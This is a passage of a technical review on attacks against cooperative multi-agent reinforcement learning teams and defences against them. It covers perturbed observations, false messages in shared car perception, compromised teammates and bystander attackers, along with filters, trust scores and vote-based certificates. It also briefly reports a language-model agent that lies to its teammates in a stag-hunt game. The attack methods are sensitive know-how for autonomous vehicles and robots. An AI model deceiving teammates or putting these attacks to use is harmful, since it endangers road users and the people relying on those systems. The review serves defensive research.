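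The certificates are also far too small for the attacks in the test. An attacker who moves all 75 inputs by η makes a change of length $\eta\sqrt{75}$, about 8.7η. An $R$ of 0.141 therefore covers η only up to 0.016, about a twelfth of the 0.20 used in some of the attacks. Ahmed computed each certificate from 500 noisy copies. Even if all 500 had agreed, $R$ would have been about 0.22, which covers η up to 0.025.

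A certificate for one decision also doesn't cover a whole run. Four robots make up to 256 decisions in 64 steps, and an attacker who changes a single uncertified one can send the team into situations it would otherwise have avoided. Each certificate relies on a random sample and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over 256 decisions, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 26%. The certificate also applies only to a robot that votes over noisy copies. With no attack, voting cut the success rate to about 65%, so Ahmed recommends using the network without voting, which leaves the robots with no certificate. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends policy smoothing to teams.

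The evidence that the robots resist attacks therefore comes from the tests. Ahmed correctly computed the gradient attacks on each defended network, but the attacks may have been weak. Ahmed attributes the ordinary team's 2.5% to a one-step attack with η = 0.20. Yet a ten-step attack with the same η, even with five random starting points, left that team at 72.5%. A longer search should rarely do worse than a single step, so the ten-step attack probably missed much more damaging changes to the observations. Under the ten-step attack, the best defence reached 82.5%, a gain of 10 percentage points, compared with 75 under the one-step attack. With η = 0.30, the ordinary team reached 42.5% and the best defence 75.8%.

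### Training for lost coordination

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains teams against an attacker that replaces agents' actions rather than making small changes to their inputs. A planning network picks a critical moment for the attacker to replace one agent's action. Over the next few steps, the attacker targets the teammates whose behaviour changes most in response, since they may be trying to help. In this training method, called WALL, the team learns from these games with QMIX or a similar algorithm.

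*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes this further with IBAL, a method that trains agents to cope when they lose track of one another. Each training game goes as follows:

1. The attacker splits the team at random into two groups.
2. For each agent, it estimates how much each input reveals about the other group's actions, using mutual information. It sets the most revealing inputs to zero, so the two groups can hardly see each other.
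3. At some steps, it replaces the smaller group's actions with the ones least related to what the other group is doing. In StarCraft, this usually makes units retreat.
4. The team learns from the game. Once it wins at least 80% of the time, the attacker starts to replace actions more often.

Setting an input to zero can be a large change, so this attack isn't limited to a small η. It is more like a blocked sensor than a subtle alteration.

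The table compares win rates on 2s3z. The gradient attack alters one randomly chosen agent's observation at each step, with η = 0.1. ERNIE is a regularisation method that penalises changes in an agent's policy when its observation changes slightly.

| Training | No attack | Gradient attack | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97.6% | 58.3% | 39.2% | 3.1% |
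| Gradient training | 96.5% | 95.7% | 61.4% | 6.2% |
| ERNIE | 97.6% | 74.7% | 49.2% | 4.2% |
| WALL | 98.9% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 13.5% |
| IBAL | 99.5% | 89.8% | 83.4% | 78.7% |

Gradient training, WALL and IBAL each worked best against the attack it trained on, but also helped against the others. WALL never trained on altered observations, yet it raised the win rate under the gradient attack on five of the study's six maps. On the sixth, 3m, the rate fell from 76% to 70%, which is within the variation between training runs. IBAL won at least 98.6% of games without an attack on every map, so its robustness didn't weaken its normal play.

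The tests used the same kinds of attack as training, with new random seeds. Nobody designed an attack specifically to defeat IBAL. An attacker who knew how IBAL teams regroup might target that behaviour instead of the agents' view of each other.

The paper also tests teams with one randomly chosen unit disabled. In this test, the ordinary QMIX team won no games on the 2s3z map. This helps explain the earlier attack by Lin and colleagues, in which a team lost every game on the same map after the attack misled a single Stalker. The loss of one useful fighter could account for most of the damage in that attack. But the IBAL team won 81.7% of its games with one unit disabled, so four units can usually win this battle if they have learned to fight without the fifth.

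Protection was weaker on SMACv2, where the units and their starting positions vary from game to game. With five units of the Terran faction, the ordinary team won 61% of games without an attack, 39% under the gradient attack and 11% under the interaction-breaking attack. IBAL won 78%, 65% and 49% in the same three conditions. Its higher win rate without an attack suggests that training on disrupted games also prepares agents for ordinary variation between games.

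### How far does robustness carry over?

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of whether robustness carries over. Li, Mao and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks in which agents control robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights or the voltage of a power grid. They trained teams without attacks, changing one training setting at a time, then exposed the teams to 13 disturbances. Six of these altered observations, six altered actions, and one varied properties of the environment such as mass. The observation attacks used η = 0.1 against all agents and η = 0.2 against one agent.

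Teams that performed better in normal conditions also tended to perform better under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Better ordinary training may therefore be enough to handle slight sensor noise but not a strong attack.

Teams that were robust to one kind of disturbance, such as altered actions, were not reliably robust to another, such as altered observations. Robustness to small changes affecting all agents was also a poor guide to robustness against a larger change affecting one. In a fleet of cars, for example, a defence tested against slight noise in every car might fail if an attacker concentrates on one.

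Li and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't carry over between kinds of disturbance, but this is stronger than their evidence. Their statistical tests show that correlations are lower between kinds than within them, not that they are zero. The teams they compared also had no training against attacks, so the comparison doesn't measure how far a defence carries over. The WALL results address that more directly. In those results, training on altered actions did help against altered observations.

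Ordinary training choices made a large difference, and in half of the tasks they affected results more than the choice of learning algorithm did. A higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy generally helped, as did Leaky ReLU, a variant of the usual function each artificial neuron applies to its input. Giving all agents one shared network often hurt, especially when they had different jobs. No single network size or overall learning rate was best across tasks, so a setting that makes drones robust may not suit traffic lights.

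With the best combination of settings for each task, reward rose by an average of 53% without a disturbance and 35% under disturbances. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they report. One of the recommended choices, "early stopping", keeps the saved network with the best combined score for normal performance, robustness and recovery, so it is almost certain to look helpful.

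The same settings also improved ERNIE, by 89% without a disturbance and 66% under disturbances. Li and colleagues had chosen these settings for teams trained without ERNIE, so this result is less open to the same objection. Tuning can therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it is. In the StarCraft comparison, the researchers tuned IBAL's settings for each map but used default values for the underlying algorithm. Ahmed kept the Adv-PPO network that did best under attack, so some of its advantage over ordinary PPO may come from that choice rather than from the training.

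## What can false messages or a compromised teammate do to other agents?

False messages can make cars collide repeatedly at junctions they normally cross safely. In one simulated road network, an attacker altered the messages reaching one car at a time, at about half of all steps, and average collisions per run rose from 0.14 to 18. Teams that send no messages are vulnerable too, because a compromised agent can mislead its teammates by how it moves.

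### How one false report spreads

Agents mostly tell each other things that the receiver can't sense, so the receiver usually can't check a message against its own sensors the way a car can check a false GPS signal. A compromised agent can also replace a whole message, which gives the attacker more freedom than changing it slightly would. Honest agents can then spread the effects of a false message, because they base their own messages partly on the ones they receive.

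Suppose cars B, C and D are driving towards a crossing in single file. Each car senses only what is within one cell, and its messages reach only one other car. An attacker controls car A, which is on another road, far from the crossing.

| Step | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B: "I have stopped in the crossing" (false) | B stops three cells before the crossing |
| 2 | B to C: "I have stopped" (true) | C stops |
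| 3 | C to D: "I have stopped" (true) | D stops |

D stopped because of the false message, even though it never received it. The message D received was true, so checking it would not have helped. B could discover that the crossing is empty by driving two cells closer, but the false message stops it from doing that. The opposite lie is more dangerous. If A reports that it is far away when it is about to enter the crossing, B may drive into A.

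The spread of false information is harder to trace when the messages are learned vectors. In *BARD-MARL*, a study of traffic signals that communicate, Murimi (2026) warns that a trained policy may route information through agents that have become faulty or hostile.

A lie may stop fooling other agents once they see what the liar does. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) tests this with language-model agents in a game that gives the highest reward when everyone hunts a stag. One agent announced that it would hunt the stag but always hunted a hare. Nearly all the others hunted the stag in the first round, but far fewer did in the second. Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually keep the same policy after training, so they can respond to a liar only in ways their training prepared them for.

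### Altering the features that cars share

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, gave an early demonstration with cars that share perception but don't learn by reinforcement. As in the image-reconstruction tests, the cars share and merge grids of learned features, but they compute these grids from laser scans and use them to detect vehicles. The attacker controls one car and changes each value in its grid by at most η = 0.1, using the detector's gradients to find changes that hide real vehicles and create false ones. The table shows average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, in percent.

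| Cars sharing | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

Precision fell from 82.2% to 7.6% when there were only two cars and one was the attacker. Random changes of the same size had no effect. Each additional honest car weakens the attack because the receiver averages the messages, so the false one counts for less. The attackers in the table planned their changes together, but when three attackers in a group of four each planned alone, precision fell only to 24.3%.

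An attacker without access to the victim's network did much worse. When Tu and colleagues calculated the changes on a substitute network they had trained and sent them to the real one, precision fell only from 82.2% to 81.3%. Attacks on images often transfer between networks because a pixel represents the same thing in both. But networks trained separately can arrange their internal features differently, so the fifth feature might mark the edge of a car in one network and empty road in the other.

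Without access to the real network, the attacker listened to real messages and trained a substitute until another network could hardly tell its messages from the real ones. The attack then lowered precision to 72.5%, but it was still far weaker than an attack using the real network. The need for the real network offers little protection to a fleet whose cars all run the same one.

Tu and colleagues also made the attack faster. Their attacker starts from the changes it used in the previous frame, shifts them to match its own movement, and improves them with one gradient step. When it started afresh in each frame, one step was much less effective, and precision with two cars stayed at 57.0%.

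### Learning which messages do the most harm

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, brought message attacks to teams trained by reinforcement learning. They take over one randomly chosen agent, which goes on acting normally and changes only its messages. A network learns by trial and error to write messages $m'$ that lower the team's reward but stay close to the original messages $m$:

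$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\,\|m' - m\|^2$$

This black-box attack needs the team's reward from many practice games.

In a game where three predators chase six prey, the attack lowered the reward of a CommNet team by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalises failed catches. Before training, the attacker's messages were close to random noise and did no obvious harm. In the junction task, Xue and colleagues attacked TarMAC, whose agents learn which messages to pay attention to. TarMAC's success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% with up to five cars and from 94.9% to 88.8% with up to 20. The second drop is smaller than the margin of error, so the attack may have had little effect on the larger team.

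In a StarCraft example, Xue and colleagues examined a teammate's network and found that the false message shifted its estimated action values enough for a wrong action to score higher than the best one. A message can have this effect without containing a false statement that a person could recognise.

### Choosing the message, the agent and the moment

According to *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025), attackers often choose which channel to attack at random or by a fixed rule. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues use gradients to choose. Their attacker knows all the networks and can intercept any message. At each step, it works as follows:

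1. For each message that agent $i$ receives from agent $j$, it calculates how strongly each number $m_{ij,k}$ affects a loss $L_i$, and adds up the sizes:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|$$

2. For each agent, it selects a fixed number of messages with the highest totals.
3. It picks as its victim the agent whose selected messages have the highest combined total.
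4. If that total is above a threshold, it attacks. Otherwise it waits.
5. It alters the selected messages in 20 gradient steps, with a change of Euclidean length at most 1.

For example, if a car receives two messages whose gradients are (0.1, −0.2) and (0.9, 0.4), the absolute values sum to 0.3 and 1.3, so the second message is the better target.

The choice of loss also matters. The usual loss, $-\log p(a^*)$, pushes the agent away from its preferred action $a^*$, where $p$ is the result of turning action values into probabilities. Standen and colleagues propose two alternatives. The maximum loss pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest value. The weighted loss favours each action according to how much worse it is than the best one:

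$$L_w = \frac{\sum_a d(a) \log p(a)}{\sum_a d(a)}, \qquad d(a) = \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)$$

A car at the junction can only stop or go, so all three losses push it towards the same wrong action, but they lead the attacker to target different cars. If a car prefers to brake and does so with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to $1-p$, while the gradients of the other two are proportional to $p$. For a car that brakes with probability 0.99, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99. An attacker using the usual loss therefore tends to pick undecided cars, for which the choice matters little, while an attacker using either of the new losses tends to pick cars with a strong reason to brake.

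This probably explains why the reward fell much further with the weighted loss. On a network of four junctions and up to 20 cars, with attacks at about half the steps, the reward fell from −28 to −32 with the usual loss and to −211 with the weighted loss.

The table shows the average number of collisions per run when cars share their full observations. The small map has one junction and up to five cars. The last two attacks use the usual loss and alter messages at random, but choose which car to attack, and when, based on its action values.

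| Attack | Small map, half of steps | Large map, a quarter of steps | Large map, half | Large map, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Gradient ranking, maximum loss | 0.83 | 11.9 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| Gradient ranking, weighted loss | 0.73 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Largest gap between best and worst action | 0.65 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| Highest ratio of best to worst action | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

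Attacks chosen by the ratio rule always changed the victim's action but caused almost no extra collisions, because they targeted cars whose choice of action hardly mattered. On the small map, gradient ranking with the maximum loss changed the action in only 55% of attacks but caused far more collisions. The gap rule did nearly as well as gradient ranking, and better at the highest attack rate, so an attacker can cause much of the same harm just by targeting the car that a bad action would hurt most.

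Choosing the messages by gradient added less. With the maximum loss and attacks at half the steps, the reward on the small map was −9.8, compared with −7.5 when the messages were chosen at random. Choosing by gradient didn't help on the large map. Standen and colleagues report that their methods had the greatest impact in half of the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate, and beat earlier attacks by an average of 42% in those cases.

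Other tasks were harder to disrupt. In one predator-prey game, the best attack reduced the average number of prey caught from 4.0 to 2.4 out of six. In a navigation game, several attacks raised the team's reward from 1.56 to about 2.0, which suggests that the team was poorly trained.

Teams that used RIAL, an older method in which agents pick from a fixed list of messages, were barely affected at the junctions. Their highest average on the large map was 0.67 collisions, up from 0.16. But the test was too easy for the defenders, because RIAL's messages are pairs of numbers such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at least 2 apart, and the attacker could move a message by only 1. The attacker could therefore never turn one valid message into another, while a compromised agent could just send a different valid message.

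In another respect, the attacker in these tests is stronger than a compromised teammate, which can falsify only its own messages. To alter the most influential message, whoever sent it, an attacker must break the authentication or get into the victim's receiver.

### Moving a car by half a metre

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, study how false data in shared perception affect a car's driving. Neural networks detect nearby vehicles and predict their paths, but a conventional controller rather than a learned one decides when to brake.

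The attacker is a member of the group with a valid identity. It alters the features it shares so that a real vehicle seems to be up to half a metre from its true position. It repeats this for three frames, and the victim's software mistakes the small errors for movement. Larger changes, such as an invented car, are easier to detect.

For example, if the false position moves 0.16 metres sideways per frame, with frames 0.1 seconds apart, the vehicle seems to drift at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed it would move another 3.2 metres in two seconds, roughly the width of a lane, so the victim brakes for a lane change that isn't happening.

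The network that merges the data doesn't give priority to the victim's own view, even though the victim's sensors can often detect the vehicle and could in principle be used to check the message. In most of the tests, the attacker also multiplied its features by two or three to outweigh those of honest cars. In single simulated frames, 75% to 94% of attempts placed the detected vehicle largely on the false position the attacker chose.

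In a driving simulation, the attack made the victim brake on 9 of 12 clear roads and cut its speed by an average of 52% within a second. The reverse attack made a stopped vehicle appear outside the lane and delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The samples were small, and the attacker was the only other car sharing data, so no honest car contradicted it.

Zhang and colleagues' attack also transferred better than Tu and colleagues' 2021 attack to a type of network it wasn't trained on. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases in a mixed fleet whose cars convert their features to a common format. The common format lets cars with different networks use each other's features, but it also removes the mismatch that made the 2021 attack hard to transfer.

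### Misleading teammates through actions

Turning off communication doesn't remove these risks, because each agent's actions also affect what its teammates observe. For example, a compromised car can make the others brake by stopping in the crossing. Unlike an attacker who alters sensor data, a compromised agent can create only physically possible situations, but its teammates may never have encountered them in training.

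*Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2022) tested four ways to control a compromised agent. The first makes the agent take random actions at random moments. The second attacks when the agent strongly prefers one action over another. The other two train a new policy for the agent, one to change its teammates' behaviour as much as possible and the other to minimise the team's reward.

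The table shows results for attackers with full knowledge of the team. In the navigation task, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In StarCraft, three marines fight three enemies. The percentages in the headings are the share of steps attacked.

| Attack | Landmarks covered, 25% | Landmarks covered, 100% | StarCraft wins, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 1.61 | 95.5% |
| Random | 1.31 | 0.50 | 32% |
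| Strong preferences | 1.31 | 0.56 | 18% |
| Change teammates' behaviour | 1.01 | 0.49 | 19% |
| Minimise team reward | 1.10 | 0.57 | 21% |

With attacks at every step, the strong-preference method lowered the team's reward by 33% in navigation and by up to 89.6% in StarCraft. The damage must have come from the attacker's actions, because an attacker that acts at every step does not choose when to attack. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the method's strength to good timing.

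Much of the StarCraft damage may come simply from losing a fighter, as in the earlier attack on a single Stalker, since in most of the attacks the compromised marine walked away until its teammates had lost. The navigation results are better evidence that a compromised agent confuses its teammates. If all three agents contributed equally, losing one would reduce the average from 1.61 landmarks to about 1.07. The average fell to about 0.5, so the other two probably did worse as well, even when the compromised agent acted at random. In one run, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate reached another, and the teammate spent the rest of the run standing between two empty landmarks.

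Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, try to steer teammates more precisely. They start from the mutual information between the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and a teammate's next action $a_i$, given the state and the other agents' actions:

$$I(a_\alpha; a_i) = H(a_i) - H(a_i \mid a_\alpha)$$

The attacker can increase this mutual information without influencing anyone. For example, a car that brakes whenever the queue ahead is about to brake will have high mutual information with the queue, even though it is only following. Li and colleagues therefore drop the last term, which rewards this kind of imitation. They replace the remaining term with a reward for moving each teammate's predicted action closer to a target. A second learning agent, used only during training, finds the targets that together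 do the most harm.

The attacker doesn't need its teammates' networks, but it trains in a simulator with access to the full state. It did more harm than earlier attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of 10 units against 11, the victims arrived at different times and spread their fire over several enemies. The study has no comparison with a team that simply lost one unit, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from misleading the others.

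A test with ten real wheeled robots that had to gather in one place gives clearer evidence. Under earlier attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. The new attack worked outside a simulator, but it misled only one of the nine, which left the group and joined the compromised robot.

### Attackers who never join the team

An attacker doesn't need to control a team member. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train adversarial agents that share the team's environment but take no part in its task.

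The bystanders can't see the team's reward, so Peng and colleagues reward them for visible signs that the team is failing, such as damage and delay. A network with memory estimates this reward from what the bystanders can see. The attack reduced win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, and success by 80% on a simulated highway and 40% at an intersection. It became more effective with more bystanders. Authenticating messages and expelling suspicious members would not stop it, because the bystanders send no messages and aren't on the team.

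A team can perform well and still be vulnerable to a hidden attacker. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers a central controller that assigns actions to agents, some of which secretly take different actions. The paper constructs two problems that produce identical records under the same attack, so the controller can't tell them apart. In at least one of them, the controller's losses measured against the worst attack grow with every episode, even though it loses no ordinary reward.

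## How can an agent act well when some incoming messages are false?

An agent can act well when some messages are false if it can check them against its own observations, or if enough honest teammates report the same fact. The defence with the strongest guarantee chooses each action by a vote across many small sets of messages. Its proof holds whatever the false messages contain, as long as there are few enough of them. But when only one teammate can see a hazard, its warning is outvoted.

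### Detecting and repairing false messages

Xue and colleagues, who trained a network to write harmful messages, also built a defence that tries to restore the originals. Their filter handles messages before the agents receive them:

1. A detector estimates the probability that each message is false, and the filter marks messages as suspect at random with those probabilities.
2. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each suspect message with its estimate of the original.
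3. The filter passes on the repaired messages together with the rest.

Training rewards the filter for raising the team's reward under attack, labelling false messages correctly, and keeping repaired messages close to the originals. The reconstructor also trains on genuine messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

At the small junction, the filter raised TarMAC's success rate under attack from 87.2% to 96.4%. At the large junction, the success rate with the filter reached 93.2%, but the margin of error was 8 points, larger than the drop caused by the attack. Both networks were necessary, since coordination stayed poor when Xue and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with random messages or the detector with a random choice of agent.

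The reconstructor can repair messages in these tests because the attacker makes only a limited change to a real message, which leaves traces of the original. A compromised car could instead send something entirely made up. Since the reconstructor reads only the message, its best repair would then be a guess that the receiver could have made without any message. Yu, Qiu and colleagues raise a similar objection in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2024).

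The filter is also less effective against an attacker that adapts to it. In the first tests, the attacker stopped learning before the filter started learning. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker learn again, the reward of a CommNet team fell by about 30% in one version of predator-prey and 20% in the other.

### Training the filter as a game

Their answer is to treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a team has two filters and faces two attacks, with these success rates:

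| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Filter 2 | 50% | 80% |

If the attacker knows that the team uses filter 1, it chooses attack B, and the team succeeds 60% of the time. If the team uses filter 2, the attacker chooses attack A, and the team succeeds 50% of the time. If the team tosses a coin before each run to choose the filter, it succeeds 70% of the time against either attack. This holds even if the attacker knows about the coin, as long as it can't see how the coin lands.

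The method, ℜ-MACRL, extends such a table row by row and column by column:

1. It plays every filter against every attacker and records the average reward.
2. It calculates the best random mix for each side.
3. It trains a new attacker against the mix of filters, and a new filter against the mix of attackers.
4. It adds both to the table and repeats, until the new ones no longer help or a set number of rounds is over.

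The mixed defence earned more than a single filter in all six tasks with one attacker, by about 2% to 11%. It also earned more in two further tasks with two attackers in a team of four, though in one of them by only 2%. These gains look small beside the 20% to 30% that an adaptive attacker took from a single filter. The main results also don't include a test in which a new attacker trains against the finished mix, which would show how much of that weakness remains.

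### Weighing each message by its reliability

Yu and colleagues leave suspect messages as they are and reduce their influence. In their method, ADMAC, an agent scores its possible actions from its own observations, and each message can then only add to or subtract from those scores:

$$v = b(h_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} w_j\, u(o_i, m_j), \qquad \pi(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{v_{a'}}}$$

Here $b$ gives the scores based on the agent's own history $h_i$, $u$ gives the scores that message $m_j$ contributes, and $w_j$ is a weight between 0 and 1. A separate network, the reliability estimator, sets the weight by comparing the message with what the agent has seen. For example, if an agent has already searched a spot and found nothing, a message that the target is there should get a low weight.

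Suppose a car has no preference of its own. A false message that the crossing is clear adds 2 to the score for driving on, and a true warning adds 1.5 to the score for braking. If both messages get full weight, the car drives on with probability 62%. If the estimator gives the false message a weight of 0.2 and the true one 0.9, the probability falls to 28%.

In training, the agents first learn to communicate without any attack. The researchers then replace some of the agents' messages with random ones or with the results of a gradient attack, and label about 300,000 examples. Finally, the estimator learns to predict the labels. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely have taken with genuine messages, so a false message can be labelled reliable and a genuine one unreliable.

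Yu and colleagues prove that giving a message more weight always raises the probability of the action that message favours most. Lowering the weight of a false message therefore makes that action less likely, but it doesn't cap the damage. A false message that adds 20 to a score at a weight of 1 still adds 2 at a weight of 0.1.

Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on three tasks with five agents each, against four attacks that weren't used to train the estimator: random noise, the most harmful of ten random messages, and two gradient attacks. ADMAC did best overall, and in predator-prey it beat an undefended TarMAC team even when nobody attacked. A version with a perfect estimator did better, so the real estimator's mistakes reduced its performance. The gradient attackers could use the agents' networks, but Yu and colleagues didn't test ADMAC against an attacker trained over many games to exploit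 it, which is the test that exposed the filter's weakness.

They acknowledge that a message's reliability is hard to judge when it contains information the receiver cannot get any other way. Such messages are also the most useful.

An agent can also judge a sender by its record. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), which concerns robots that don't learn by reinforcement, each transmission from robot $j$ to robot $i$ comes with a score $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for how trustworthy it seems. Robot $i$ keeps a running total,

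$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{s=0}^{t}\Big(\alpha_{ij}(s) - \frac{1}{2}\Big)$$

and ignores robot $j$ while the total is negative. Single scores can be wrong, but the errors tend to cancel out over time. A patient attacker can exploit the total, however. After 100 honest transmissions that score 0.6, a robot has 10 points in hand and can send 100 false ones that score 0.4 before its neighbour stops listening. Cars that meet once at a junction have hardly any record to go on.

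Teams of language models face the same problem. According to *To trust or not to trust* (2025), these agents treat every message as part of their context without checking it. The paper proposes a system that scores messages on six aspects of trustworthiness.

### Voting over small sets of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, don't try to find the false messages. Their method, AME, relies on honest messages agreeing with one another:

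1. During training, each agent reads only $k$ of its incoming messages at every step, chosen at random. There are no attacks at this stage.
2. In use, the agent forms every possible set of $k$ messages and runs the same network on each set.
3. If the actions come from a fixed list, it takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as a steering angle, it takes the median.

In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 possible pairs. If two of the messages are false, the six honest ones form 15 of those pairs, so most pairs are free of false messages, whatever the false messages contain. With sets of three, only 20 of the 56 are free of false messages, which is no longer a majority.

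| False messages out of eight | Clean sets of one | Clean sets of two | Clean sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 21 of 28 | 35 of 56 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 15 of 28 | 20 of 56 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 28 | 10 of 56 |

Larger sets give the network more information for each vote but are more likely to include a false message. To withstand three false messages out of eight, an agent has to base each vote on a single message. With four false messages, no set size lets most of the votes come from sets without a false message.

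Sun and colleagues tested AME with sets of two messages. In one task, nine agents look for food of their own colour and tell each other where they have seen it. In the other, ten distributors share figures on customer demand. The attacks ranged from random messages to messages from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward. With one or two false messages, AME kept the victim's reward close to its level without an attack. With three, which is beyond the guarantee, AME still did better than an undefended agent. Under the strongest attacks, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages, and adversarial training didn't help.

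These experiments test one agent's judgement rather than teamwork, since in both tasks an agent's actions don't affect the others and the attacker misleads one victim at a time. The vote may also provide only part of the protection. In the food task, an agent that read a single random pair of messages, with no vote, still earned much more under attack than an undefended agent. Some of the protection therefore seems to come from reading fewer messages and learning to manage with few.

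### What the certificate promises

The certificate has one condition for each kind of action. Let $N$ be the number of agents, $C$ the largest number of false messages and $k$ the set size. For actions from a fixed list, the winning action's votes $u_{\max}$ must outnumber the sets that could contain a false message:

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 28 − 15 = 13, so the winner needs at least 14 votes. An agent can check this at every step without knowing which messages are false, as long as it has a correct upper limit on their number. For continuous actions, the condition is that most sets are clean:

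$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For a fixed list, the certificate guarantees that at least one clean set supports the chosen action, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the action follows the honest majority. If 14 clean sets favour braking and one favours driving on, the two lying agents can make the other 13 sets favour driving on, creating a 14–14 tie in which driving on would meet the condition.

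The guarantee on reward is also a worst-case bound. If both conditions hold at every step, the agent's total reward under attack is at least the lowest total it could get by reading $k$ random messages at each step without an attack. The guarantee therefore does not rule out a collision under attack if unlucky draws of messages could lead to one without an attacker.

For continuous actions, each component of the chosen action lies between values that clean sets suggest. In Sun and colleagues' example, if honest messages suggest 40 or 50 miles per hour, then 45 is also safe. But an in-between value can be unsafe for steering. Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle, and eight clean sets suggest left, seven suggest right, and the 13 other sets suggest straight on. The median is straight on, so the car would hit the obstacle.

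The matching limit on the loss of reward is

$$V_{\text{attack}} \ge V_{\text{clean}} - \frac{d_R + \gamma V_{\max} d_P}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $V_{\text{clean}}$ is the expected total without an attack and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total. Among the actions in the allowed range, $d_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward, and $d_P$, between 0 and 2, is the largest difference in the probabilities of what happens next. In a simulator where each action determines exactly what follows, even two nearly equal accelerations lead to different states, so $d_P$ is 2. With γ = 0.99 and a largest total of 100, the formula then subtracts at least 19,800, and the limit is useless. For continuous actions, the evidence comes from the experiments.

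### When only one teammate sees the hazard

Suppose a lorry hides a cyclist from a car, but some of the car's eight teammates can see the cyclist. All their messages are true, and a set of two messages counts as a vote for braking if either one contains a warning.

| Teammates who warn | Votes to brake | Votes to drive on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 |

With one or two witnesses, the car drives on. With one witness, the certificate even holds, because driving on gets 21 votes, which is more than 13, and clean sets without the warning support it.

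Changing how the car counts votes would not solve this, because two liars who invent a cyclist look the same to it as two honest teammates who have seen one. A rule that uses only the current messages and trusts every sender equally must treat both cases alike. If it ignores any two liars, it also ignores any two honest witnesses, so the car needs at least three witnesses before it responds to any hazard. In general, withstanding $C$ liars takes at least $C + 1$ honest sources for the same fact.

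The car could brake whenever it receives even one warning, but then a single lying sender could stop traffic. Braking may still be the right choice if a collision is far worse than a delay. Otherwise the car needs evidence from outside the messages, such as its own sensors or the sender's track record, though its sensors can't detect a cyclist hidden behind a lorry.

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, AME performed badly even with no attack, which they attributed to this loss of exclusive information. Their teams were also small. With four incoming messages, AME can withstand one false message only if each vote uses a set of one message. The tests under attack also put AME at a disadvantage because each message is false with a fixed probability. At 0.3, a level they used in one test, at least two of four messages are false 35% of the time, and then no set size leaves a majority of sets free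 of false messages.

### Spreading information over more channels

The newest direct comparison favours a simpler idea, which is to stop teams from relying on a few important messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* found that 30% of the channels between agents carried nearly 70% of the communication in a method called T2MAC. The paper's defence, DMAC, trains an adversary to block the channels whose loss hurts the team most, while blocking as few as possible. The team then retrains with those channels blocked and learns to use others. In StarCraft, this nearly doubled the use of the least-used channel without increasing overall communication.

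The table shows success rates for T2MAC teams, first without an attack and then against an attacker that learned to minimise their reward.

| Defence | StarCraft | Navigation | Junction | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% / 28% | 87% / 30% | 92% / 46% | 89% / 38% |
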